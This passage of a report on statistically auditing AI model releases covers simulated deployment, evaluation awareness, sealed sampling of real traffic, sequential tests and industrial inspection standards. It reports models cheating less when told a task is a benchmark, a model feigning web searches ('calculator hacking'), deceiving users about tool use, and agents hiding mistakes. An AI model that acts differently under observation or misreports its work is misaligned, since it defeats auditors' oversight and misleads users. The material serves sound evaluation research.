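The penalty also requires someone other than the developer, such as a cloud platform or an app store, to observe the traffic. An auditor without such a partner can report a separate failure rate for each kind of session, in this example 1% for easy sessions and 15% for hard ones. Customers could then weight those rates by their own mix of sessions. Each kind of session needs a large enough sample, for the same reason that small groups do.

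### Simulating deployment with old conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can sample that model's traffic instead of forecasting the new model's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same checks to real traffic to test the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The check on GPT-5.4 used roughly 700,000 samples of traffic from after its release.

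The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble in the past, were right in seven.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation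 was more accurate than that assumption in eight.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. Without the environment errors, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its test environment more easily than it can predict what users will ask for.

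An auditor could allow for such errors with a safety margin. If real failure rates may be five times the simulated ones, ruling out a real rate of 1% takes 1,497 clean examples. With a factor of 21, it takes 6,290. These factors are a rough guide at best because Williams and colleagues measured them on much rarer behaviour, mostly well below one reply in a thousand.

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their work depends on files, networks and other programs, and an untested model should not have access to live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the agent's tool responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original session,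 the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside auditors rarely have private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasting with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which may be acceptable for a first estimate. The forecasting results also exclude business customers and programming tools, so a coding agent for businesses would need its own validation.

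### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that a model is less likely to take them for an evaluation. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of records from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

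Newer models often consider, without prompting, whether they are being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

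An audit is still valid if the model suspects a test but behaves no differently, or if it is equally suspicious in real use. There is little public evidence about how such suspicion affects behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative.

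Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model found that these signs were connected to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. An auditor needs that information to correct a failure rate.

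deVadoss gives a simple formula for the correction. Suppose a model's real failure rate is p, it recognises a share d of the audit examples, and recognition reduces its failures by a fraction ε. The failure rate in the audit is then

p × (1 − d × ε).

The next table applies this to an auditor who wants 95% confidence that the real failure rate is below 1%. The 80% reduction is close to Fable 5.2's change on the cheating task, and 96% is the share of runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test. These figures come from different models and tests, so the table's combinations are only illustrations.

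| Share of examples recognised (d) | Reduction in failures (ε) | Failure rate in the audit | Clean examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1% | 299 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.6% | 498 |
| 96% | 80% | 0.23% | 1,290 |
| 96% | 100% | 0.04% | 7,488 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

An auditor who assumes that audit examples represent deployment may easily approve a bad model. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 6% of the time, above the limit of 5%, but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. An audit of 400 examples wrongly certifies the system 0.2% of the time if the system recognises none of the examples as tests, 8.7% if it recognises half, and 74.3% if it recognises all of them.

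Because an auditor seldom knows d or ε, making the examples harder to recognise as tests is usually better than adding more of them. Probes can help find the recognisable ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829. The one they chose for further work, because it did best on other collections of prompts, had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

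They then applied it to four collections that researchers use to test for deception. The probe classified these shares of the prompts as tests:

- insider trading: 100%
- deliberate underperformance: 94%
- role-playing: 81%
- AI Liar, a set of short and fairly lifelike situations: 37%

This problem affects deception probes as well as the models they inspect. In some of the collections, deceptive conversations looked more like tests than honest ones did. Some of a deception probe's measured sensitivity could therefore come from detecting signs of a test, which real deception would lack. Nguyen and colleagues say this pattern needs more investigation. Their own probe gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions, so it responds partly to format. Also, a signal inside a model that separates tests from real use does not necessarily affect what the model does.

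An auditor could still run such a probe on both the audit examples and a sample of real traffic, then replace the audit examples that stand out. The probe was much less effective for changing the model's behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, adding the probe's direction to its activations restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy. A sentence suggesting that the model was in deployment restored 83%.

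### Sampling real traffic under seal

deVadoss proposes removing the difference between tests and real use by making real sessions the test. The auditor first decides at random which of the next N sessions to inspect, for example 400 out of 100,000. Before the first session begins, the auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to that list, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the list from the commitment, and the auditor cannot later change the list without detection. After the sessions have run, someone judges the selected ones, and the auditor opens the envelope to show that they were the ones chosen in advance.

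Nothing the model encounters during a session shows whether that session is on the list for inspection, so the model cannot behave better on inspected sessions than on others, however well it recognises tests. In the calculation above, the chance of wrongly certifying the system with a 6% failure rate therefore stays at 0.2%. The auditor also doesn't need a declared mix of traffic, because the sample comes from real traffic. Small groups still need their own samples.

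The scheme has several practical requirements:

- Someone has to be able to tell afterwards whether a session was a failure. As with flag review, this is easier for false reports than for hidden intentions, whose labels are in doubt.
- The judging must leave no trace that the model could notice while it is working.
- The judges must be independent, since a developer who controls the verdicts can corrupt the result without touching the sample.
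- To use a probe, the auditor also needs the stored transcripts and the same version of the model, so that the activations can be reproduced. Customers may object to the storage.

deVadoss leaves open the case of a model that changes its own traffic, for instance by driving away the users with the hardest problems. All the supporting numbers are synthetic, and deVadoss names a trial on a real software agent as the next step.

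Before release there is no real traffic to seal, so the auditor cannot apply the full method when the deployment decision is due. The developer could run a limited pilot instead. The auditor would use simulated sessions to decide whether the pilot may start, and a sealed sample from the pilot to decide whether it may expand. If the pilot has 10,000 sessions, finding no failures in 299 chosen at random would rule out a 1% failure rate across the pilot. The result would apply to the wider release only if later customers use the agent in much the same way. The developer would also have to accept that any failure the auditor found had already reached a customer.

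## Stopping early, adaptive testing and repeated audits

Under the plan (132, 3), an auditor who finds four failures in the first ten sessions already knows that the model has failed. Methods that let the auditor stop early in clear cases can shorten the average audit by a third or more. But ordinary tests lose their guarantees if the auditor stops as soon as the results look good, or if the developer resubmits a model until it passes.

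### Double sampling

A double sampling plan adds a second sample only when the first is inconclusive. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. With two or three defects, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the two samples together have at most four defects. For an unlimited lot, this plan passes 96.8% of models that fail 1% of the time and 9.3% of those that fail 5% of the time, so it meets the same two conditions as (132, 3).

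The size of the audit now depends on the results, so planners use the average sample number (ASN):

ASN = n₁ + n₂ × P(the first sample is inconclusive).

If a model fails 1% of the time, there is a 20.8% chance that the first 88 sessions contain two or three failures and the auditor has to inspect another 88. The average sample number (ASN) is therefore 88 + 88 × 0.208, or about 106, and the maximum is 176. The textbook warns that double sampling is impractical when each test is slow, as with food samples that take two or three days to analyse, but this is not a problem for transcripts that an auditor can read one at a time.

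### Wald's running score

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, took this idea to its limit by checking after every item whether to stop. The auditor keeps a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the results so far are from a bad model than from an acceptable one. With failure rates of 5% and 1%, each session changes the score by one of two amounts:

- a failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609;
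- a clean session adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.0412.

A single failure therefore cancels about 39 clean sessions. A guide from RAC, a reliability centre of the US Department of Defense, gives Wald's approximate limits for the score. With a producer's risk alpha of 5% and a consumer's risk beta of 10%, the auditor rejects the model when the score reaches

ln[(1 − beta)/alpha] = ln 18 = 2.890

and accepts it when the score falls to

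ln[beta/(1 − alpha)] = ln 0.105 = −2.251.

With no failures, the score reaches the lower limit after 2.251/0.0412 = 54.6 sessions, so the auditor can accept after 55 clean sessions in a row. The same arithmetic gives a table that an auditor could use without calculating logarithms.

| Failures so far | Accept at session | Reject if the latest failure came by session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
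| 1 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 135 | 9 |
| 3 | 175 | 49 |
| 4 | 215 | 90 |

Suppose the only failure occurs in session 20. The score is −0.78 after 19 clean sessions, and the failure raises it to 0.83. Another 75 clean sessions bring it down to −2.27, so the auditor accepts the model at session 95.

Now suppose sessions 12, 30 and 41 are failures. The score is 1.16 after the first failure and 2.06 after the second. Ten clean sessions lower it to 1.65, and the third failure raises it to 3.26, so the auditor rejects the model at session 41.

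| True failure rate | Fixed plan (132, 3) | Average for the double plan | Average for Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 | 106 | 85 |
| 2.5% | 132 | 129 | 118 |
| 5% | 132 | 114 | 71 |

Each failure moves the score so far that a score crossing the upper limit usually overshoots it. The test's actual producer's risk is therefore only 2.9%, and its consumer's risk is just over 10%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with the same two risks has a smaller average sample size at either of the two failure rates.

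The reduction in sessions matters most when the fixed plan is large. An auditor who only counts flags from a probe with 60% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate needs about 7,200 sessions under a fixed plan to tell a flawless model from one that fails 1% of the time. With the same 5% error risks, Wald's test needs on average about 3,700 sessions if the model is flawless and about 3,400 if it fails 1% of the time.

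The test can also run for a long time. If a model's true failure rate is 2.5%, about a third of audits are still undecided after 132 sessions, the fixed plan's sample size. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* recommends stopping at that point and applying the fixed plan's limit, but says that the limits need adjusting. If the auditor didn't adjust the earlier limits, the consumer's risk here would rise to 13.4%, because some bad models pass early and others pass at the cut-off. A cap of three times the fixed sample, here 396 sessions, leaves both risks almost unchanged.

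BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* allows sequential sampling of a single lot if the lot is large and the expected failure rate is well below 10%, conditions that most model audits meet. The standard also assumes that failures are independent, so an auditor using such a plan should not test 25 variants of one scenario in a row.

### Stopping when the result looks good

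Wald's limits account for a decision after every session, while those of an ordinary test hold for only one decision, at a sample size chosen in advance. For a failure limit of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, an auditor could choose a plan of 45 sessions with no failures allowed, 77 with one, 105 with two, or 132 with three. An auditor who tries these plans in turn and stops at the first one the model passes gives a bad model four chances to pass.

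| Sessions inspected | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 5% failure rate has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 9.9% |
| 77 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 105 | 2 | 17.6% |
| 132 | 3 | 19.9% |

Every plan in the table is sound by itself, but the consumer's risk has doubled, and it keeps rising if the auditor continues testing. A p-value is the chance of results at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who checks a p-value continuously and waits long enough is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. In an audit that presumes the model is bad, that means eventually approving a bad model.

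### Evidence that stays valid

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. The usual explanation is a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the model fails in at least 5% of sessions. Each clean session multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the model fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is

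0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

If the model fails more often, the average is below 1. The auditor therefore cannot expect to make money when the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 10% chance of *ever* reaching 10, and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

To keep the consumer's risk at 5%, the auditor accepts the model once the stake reaches 20, which takes 73 clean sessions. A zero-failure plan fixed in advance takes only 59, but the longer plan allows the auditor to check the results at any time, stop when the money runs out, and resume later if more becomes available.

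### Choosing cases as the audit proceeds

Auditors often choose their next example based on what the last one showed. If a coding agent gives an odd account of a failed database migration, a good auditor will want to see more migrations. Under an ordinary sampling plan, testing those extra migrations would bias the estimate of the overall failure rate.

Zhou and colleagues ask what an auditor can conclude from such a search. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold. They then test two opposed hypotheses:

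- *The model's hypothesis:* the system has no failure mode. If the evidence refutes this, the system fails the audit.
- *The auditor's hypothesis:* within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will have settled on groups where the system falls short. If the evidence refutes this, the system passes.

Before each case, the auditor picks a group, draws an input from it at random and bets that the system will do badly. If no failure mode exists, the bet is fair or unfavourable for every group, so the auditor may use everything learned so far to choose one. The auditor can also adjust the size of the bet. The most effective version in the experiments estimated the group's accuracy as the audit went on and spread the initial stake over many possible starting points, so that an unproductive early search did not use it all up.

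One experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. The accuracy threshold was 85%, a group had to contain at least 5% of the questions, and the risk of a wrong verdict was 5%. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. So few were enough because each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.7, if the auditor bets that accuracy in the group is 60%. Four wrong answers in a row take the stake past 20.

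Auditors who had to find the weakness needed more questions, but they still did much better than those who sampled every subject equally, who often passed the flawed system. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the system did pass that audit, but warn that people could take them as proof of robustness.

They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, safety and other social needs from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Eleven of the 28 categories were below the 83% threshold. The automated auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

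The figure of about 20 cases applies only to finding a large weakness that the auditor already suspects. Passing a model takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can give useful evidence for a pass before the search budget ends, because the search might still find a weakness. After their budget of 40 cases, each correct answer multiplies the stake by at most 1/0.85, so a pass takes at least 19 more correct answers, or nearly 60 cases in total. If the limit were a 1% failure rate, each clean session would multiply the stake by at most 1/0.99, and a pass would take at least 299 clean sessions on top of the budget.

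A pass certifies that the system is robust only if the auditor's search would eventually settle on a failure mode whenever one exists. Even then, the proof holds only as the budget grows without limit. Auditors can improve the search's chances by combining expert suspicions with some random exploration, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, but no calculation on the results can show that the search was good enough. Auditors who write their own cases must also judge how common each group is in real use.

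### Submitting the same model again

Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing an audit. If the developer resubmits it after each rejection and every audit uses a new sample, the chance that it passes at least one of five is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Resubmission also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is good. If a fifth of submitted models are bad, allowing up to five attempts at the customary risks raises the share of bad models among those accepted from about 2.6% to about 9%.

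An auditor who expects up to five attempts can allow a 2% consumer's risk for each, which keeps the total at or below 10%. For failure rates of 1% and 5%, the smallest plan then grows from (132, 3) to (237, 5). If the developer has not changed the model, it is better to keep the old results. With an e-process, the auditor continues from the stake at which the last audit stopped, so earlier failures still count and the total risk doesn't grow.

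Developers usually do change a rejected model before they resubmit it. The old results then describe a different lot, but each new version gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss compares three ways to ration a 5% error allowance over repeated audits:

- *Halving:* the first audit may have a 2.5% risk of wrongly certifying a bad model, the second 1.25%, and so on.
- *Resetting:* every audit gets the full 5%.
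- *Earning it back:* the developer has a balance and risks part of it on each audit. A certificate adds to the balance, while a failed attempt costs slightly more than the amount risked.

The next table shows results from 5,000 simulated series of 24 audits, with 400 examples per audit. In each audit, there was a 70% chance that the system's failure rate was 2%, which was acceptable, and a 30% chance that it was 5%, exactly at the limit.

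| Method | Chance of at least one false certificate | Share of acceptable systems certified | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 21% | At most a 5% chance of ever issuing a false certificate |
| Resetting | 23.1% | 94% | At most a 5% risk in each audit, with no limit over the series |
| Earning it back | 33.8% | 92% | A limit on false certificates as a share of all certificates |

More exactly, the last guarantee limits the expected number of false certificates to 5% of the expected total plus 0.95. Resetting the allowance did slightly better than requiring developers to earn it back in this simulation, but only because most of the systems were good. If every system were bad, developers whose allowance was reset would keep receiving certificates at the same rate, all of them false, whereas a developer who had to earn the allowance back would soon use it up.

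deVadoss suggests that the share of false certificates is arguably what a regulator cares about. That seems right for moderate harms spread over many products. If one bad deployment could be catastrophic, the chance of *any* false certificate matters more, and halving is the only one of the three methods that limits it.

Halving the allowed risk at each audit certified so few good systems largely because the simulation kept every audit at 400 examples. By the fifteenth audit, it certified almost nothing. A developer could run larger audits as the allowed risk shrinks. In a zero-failure plan with a limit of 5%, each halving adds only about 14 clean examples. Plans that allow some failures need a larger increase, but the number of examples still grows slowly.

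A developer might also split one product into several deployments and claim a new allowance for each. deVadoss would prevent this by setting one allowance for the whole company, which could divide it among its products. The regulator would then need to know which company is responsible for each deployment.

### When the model changes

An updated model is a new lot, so the old result does not automatically cover it. deVadoss applies the same rule to changes in an agent's memory or resource limits. The rule is strict, but even a small change to the standing instructions could make an agent hide more of its mistakes. An update can also change the model's activations, so the auditor may need to measure the probe's error rates again.

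Instead of doing a new audit after an update, an auditor can argue that the update could not have raised the failure rate by much. Suppose an audit showed that the old version fails less than 1% of the time. The auditor then runs both versions on 299 new tasks and finds none on which only the new version fails. With 95% confidence, the update has added at most one percentage point, so the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 2%. This method takes as many tasks as a new audit and gives a weaker result, so it is worth using only if comparing two versions takes much less work than judging one, for example because software can confirm that most of the logs match.

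Small increases in the failure rate can also add up. If a company approves any update that raises the rate by at most one percentage point, a model that starts at 1% could reach 6% after five updates.

In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) study this problem in systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts. Some rules for deciding whether to deploy a rewrite check that no category of task gets much worse. Hamm and Zhang prove that checking against the current version limits the loss from each update but not the total loss. They also prove that checking against the original version limits the total loss, however many updates follow. In their simulations, with a tolerance of five points per update, the check against the current version let one category fall by up to 50 points.

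They also ran experiments in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised a prompt for six kinds of maths task. When the approval rule considered only the average score, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. None of the losses remained in the final prompt, so an auditor who tested only that version would have missed them all, although users would have had the worse versions in the meantime. No such losses occurred in 30 runs with a check against the original version, or against the best level each category had reached. The runs were too short to show losses building up under a check against the current version. They also measured accuracy on maths, so they are evidence about approval rules, not about deception.

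### Reused examples

If a developer sees the 299 sessions an auditor will use to judge the next version, the developer can train the model until it passes all of them. The result would then show almost nothing about other sessions. Testing many versions and keeping one that passes can have a similar effect, even if the developer never sees the sessions. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each with a 1% failure rate, to the same 299 sessions. If the versions fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 299.

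Hamm and Zhang measured both effects by letting their prompt-writing system choose among revisions on one small test set for 100 rounds. The table gives the apparent improvement minus the improvement on a large separate test.

| Test examples per category | The model could see the test examples | The model could not see them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

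With 40 examples per category, the exaggeration was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor trying to rule out a 1% failure rate has less room for error, because one or two memorised failures can change the verdict.

Drawing new examples for every audit avoids the problem, and a sealed sample of real traffic is new by design. If new examples are too expensive, the auditor can keep the set secret and tell the developer only whether the model passed. Hamm and Zhang prove that the developer then learns so little that the auditor can safely reuse the set for a limited number of acceptances. By their formula, at 95% confidence and with one category of task, a set used for 20 decisions with up to five acceptances must be about six times as large as a new set for a single decision. That is still much smaller than 20 new sets combined. But the formula covers the worst case, and a margin of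 error of one percentage point would take more than 100,000 examples. The formula is therefore better support for keeping the set secret than for any particular sample size for rare failures.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A developer whose model fails needs the failing transcripts to fix the cause, and outsiders need the failure count to judge how strong a pass was. An auditor can release both once the set is retired, but must then collect new examples for the next audit.

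## Whether existing inspection standards can set probe-set sizes

Factory inspectors usually look up a sampling plan in a published table rather than calculate one from two error risks. The most widely used tables are a poor fit for auditing a model release, because they are designed to protect the buyer over a series of lots and can give weak protection on any single lot. A less familiar standard for isolated lots fits much better, but with either, the auditor still has to decide what counts as a failure and how far to trust the probe.

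### From a lot size to a sampling plan

The best-known sampling tables began as a US military standard, MIL-STD-105. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces them to wartime work by the Army, the Navy and a research group at Columbia University, which the military combined into one standard in 1950. The American National Standards Institute adopted the 1963 version as Z1.4, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes as ISO 2859. The military cancelled its last edition in February 1995. The cancellation notice, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), refers buyers to Z1.4 as one acceptable replacement. ISO published a third edition of its version, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026. According to NIST, the basic tables have stayed the same through the revisions.

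To use the tables, an inspector first chooses an AQL and an inspection level. Level II is the usual one, level I gives smaller samples and level III larger ones. Four special levels exist for cases where the inspector can afford only a few items and has to tolerate large risks. The inspector then goes through three steps:

1. The lot size and the inspection level give a code letter, which stands for a sample size.
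2. The code letter and the AQL give the sample size n and the number of failures allowed, c.
3. Inspection starts under the "normal" plan and moves to a "tightened" or "reduced" plan depending on how successive lots fare.

Suppose an auditor treats 5,000 sessions of a coding agent as the lot and chooses level II and an AQL of 1.5%. The code letter is L, for which the normal plan is to inspect 200 sessions and accept the lot if at most seven fail. The tightened plan allows only five failures. The binomial sum gives the OC curves for both plans.

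| True failure rate | Chance of passing, normal plan (200, 7) | Chance of passing, tightened plan (200, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 1.5% | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| 2% | 95.1% | 78.7% |
| 3% | 74.6% | 44.3% |
| 4% | 45.0% | 18.6% |
| 5% | 21.3% | 6.2% |
| 6% | 8.3% | 1.8% |

At an AQL of 1.5%, a model that fails 4% of the time has a 45% chance of passing the normal plan. That chance, called the consumer's risk, does not fall to 10% until the failure rate reaches about 5.8%. A reader could easily mistake "inspected to an AQL of 1.5%" for evidence that the model fails no more than 1.5% of the time. Relative to the AQL, the gap is wider for rare failures. At an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest sample in the tables is 125, with no failures allowed. A model that fails 1.8% of the time, 18 times the AQL, would pass that plan one time in ten.

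The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) warned that the acceptable quality level (AQL) alone does not describe the consumer's protection on individual lots, and referred readers to the operating characteristic (OC) curve. The last military edition (Department of Defense, 1989) defined the AQL as the limit of a satisfactory process average in a continuous series of lots. That definition is narrower than a failure rate at which a single model should nearly always pass, and it makes little sense for a model that an auditor inspects once.

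### Lot size

A finished batch of lamps has a fixed lot size, but the lot size for a model is largely the developer's choice. If the agent runs 5,000 sessions a day, the developer could call one day's sessions the lot, which leads to the plan above. If the developer instead calls six months of the same agent's sessions the lot, there are 900,000, and the same AQL and inspection level lead to a plan that samples 800 sessions and allows up to 21 failures. The consumer's risk then reaches 10% at a failure rate of about 3.5% instead of 5.8%.

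Taking larger samples from larger lots makes economic sense because a wrong decision about a large lot costs more and the cost of inspection is spread over more items. That reasoning would assign a widely used model the largest sample in the table, but that is still only 800 sessions at this AQL. Lot size has so little effect on the OC curve that an auditor who starts from the two failure rates and the two risks can ignore it.

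### Protection through switching

The tables offset the normal plan's leniency by tying the level of inspection to the supplier's record. Under the 1989 rules, the inspector switches to the tightened plan when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and returns to the normal plan after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots in total fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops using the procedure until the supplier has corrected the cause. A supplier with ten consecutive passes, few defects and steady production can qualify for reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples.

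ISO says these rules are how its 2026 edition protects the consumer. The new edition also adds "skip-lot" inspection, in which inspectors check only some randomly chosen lots from a supplier with a very good record. Applied to AI, that would mean releasing some versions of a model without an audit.

The switching rules still let some poor releases through. Suppose a developer submits a series of releases that each fail 4% of the time, well above the AQL of 1.5%. On average, nearly four are inspected before tightened inspection begins, and about six more before the procedure stops. About three of those ten or so pass. A manufacturer may not mind much about receiving three poor batches of screws, but each release of a deceptive coding agent may reach every customer.

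A one-off release lacks this protection because it is inspected only once, under the normal plan, so the consumer's risk of that plan is the final risk.

### Whether frequent updates form a series

A developer could reply that it updates its models every few weeks, so its releases do form a series. Successive versions often share a base model, training data and staff, so a good record is some evidence about the next version. ISO allowed for such evidence outside the switching rules. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1985), its earlier standard for single lots, noted that knowledge of a supplier's quality system may play a major part in deciding whether to accept a lot.

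But ISO intends the switching rules for discrete products from "one producer using one production process", and the military rules called for lots made under essentially the same conditions. With each new version, the developer has changed something about the model, and that change may affect how often the model misleads its users. A record of past passes is least informative when the changes are largest. Reduced inspection would give a developer its smallest audit after a long run of minor updates, perhaps when it is about to release a much more capable model.

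The timing is awkward too. At one release a month, the ten releases in the example above would take most of a year.

The rules fit better if the series consists of traffic instead of releases. Once a model is in use, each week's sessions come from the same process, as long as the developer doesn't change the model. An auditor could inspect 200 random sessions a week under the plan (200, 7) and use the two-failures-in-five rule as an alarm. If the true failure rate stays at 1.5%, a false alarm occurs about once in 40 years. If customers start to bring harder work and the rate rises to 4%, the alarm takes just under four weeks on average to go off. At 3%, it takes about ten. But this is monitoring, which starts only after someone has decided to deploy. The sequential tests described earlier would probably need fewer sessions, since they use the exact number of failures and not only whether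 each week passed.

### The standard for isolated lots

The closest match for a model release is the second part of the same series, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), known as ISO 2859-2. It applies to one-off lots and to series of lots too short for switching rules, and it indexes its plans by the LQ instead of the AQL. The chance of accepting a lot at the LQ is usually below 10%. ISO's last review of this edition closed in June 2025, and the American National Standards Institute's shop lists ISO 2859-2:2020 as the most recent version, with no amendments.

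According to the 1985 ISO edition, a separate standard was necessary because many users took a single plan from the AQL tables, ignored the switching rules and still claimed "AQL" protection. Others redefined the AQL to suit "so-called unique products", or argued that their industry was special. An AI company would be making the first of these mistakes if it picked a plan from the normal table and advertised its AQL without following the switching rules.

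That edition had two procedures. Procedure A was for lots that both sides regarded as isolated. Procedure B was for a supplier who saw the lot as one of a series and a consumer who saw only the one delivery. An AI developer and its customers are in roughly this position. Procedure B measured the consumer's risk on that lot and the producer's risk on the production process. It also excluded plans that allow no failures, replacing them with inspection of every item. The scope of the 2020 edition mentions only lots that both sides regard as isolated.

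The standard's preferred LQ values include 5%, the limit in most of the examples so far. The 2020 revision extended the lower end of the list from 0.5% to 0.05%. At 0.05%, a plan that allows no failures and has a consumer's risk of 10% needs about 4,600 examples, so the standard covers failure rates that few auditors could afford to test with human readers.

ISO 2859-2 has two drawbacks for an audit. First, at least in the 1985 version, the lot size still helps to select the plan, so the auditor must again choose arbitrarily between a day's sessions and six months' worth. Second, the user fixes the consumer's side and accepts whatever producer's risk results. The 1985 version was meant to show the quality level that passes 95% of the time next to each plan, which auditors would do well to copy. Still, the search for n and c described earlier gives an auditor both risks directly and needs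 no lot size. *Attribute Sampling Plans* also turns to custom plans for isolated lots. The useful part of ISO 2859-2 for an auditor is its principle that a buyer with only one lot to judge should start from the LQ.

### Dodge and Romig's plans

The telephone engineers' tables also protect the buyer directly, but many of them rely on sorting rejected lots, a step that a model audit lacks. This sorting, called "rectification", puts a ceiling on the average share of defective pieces that leaves inspection, however bad the incoming lots are. Quality engineers call this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit.

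*Attribute Sampling Plans* works through lots of 2,000 items with the plan (50, 2). If N is the lot size and P the chance of acceptance, the average outgoing failure rate is

P × p × (N − n)/N.

At an incoming failure rate of 1%, nearly every lot passes and the outgoing rate is just under 1%. At 4%, about a third of lots fail inspection and come out clean, which brings the average outgoing rate down to 2.6%. At 10%, most lots fail inspection, and the outgoing rate is 1.1%. The outgoing rate is highest, at about 2.7%, when the incoming rate is near 4% or 5%.

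A developer could do something similar during deployment by having a person check every session of a model that failed its audit before the customer receives the work. This might be practical for a coding agent that makes a few large changes a day, but hopeless for a chatbot. It also depends on how many failures the reviewers catch. If they catch only 60%, a model that fails 10% of the time leaves customers with an average failure rate of about 4.6%, instead of 1.1% with perfect checking, and the ceiling on that average disappears.

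### Accepting only on zero

Liuzza and Pap report in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* that in 1986 the US Department of Defense ordered AQLs removed from all its specifications. Outright acceptance based on a sample then required that the sample contain no defects. Accordingly, the 1989 edition of the tables included an instruction to specification writers not to require AQLs. The department came to prefer MIL-STD-1916, which has matched sets of plans for pass-or-fail inspection, measured values and continuous production, all indexed by seven "verification levels".

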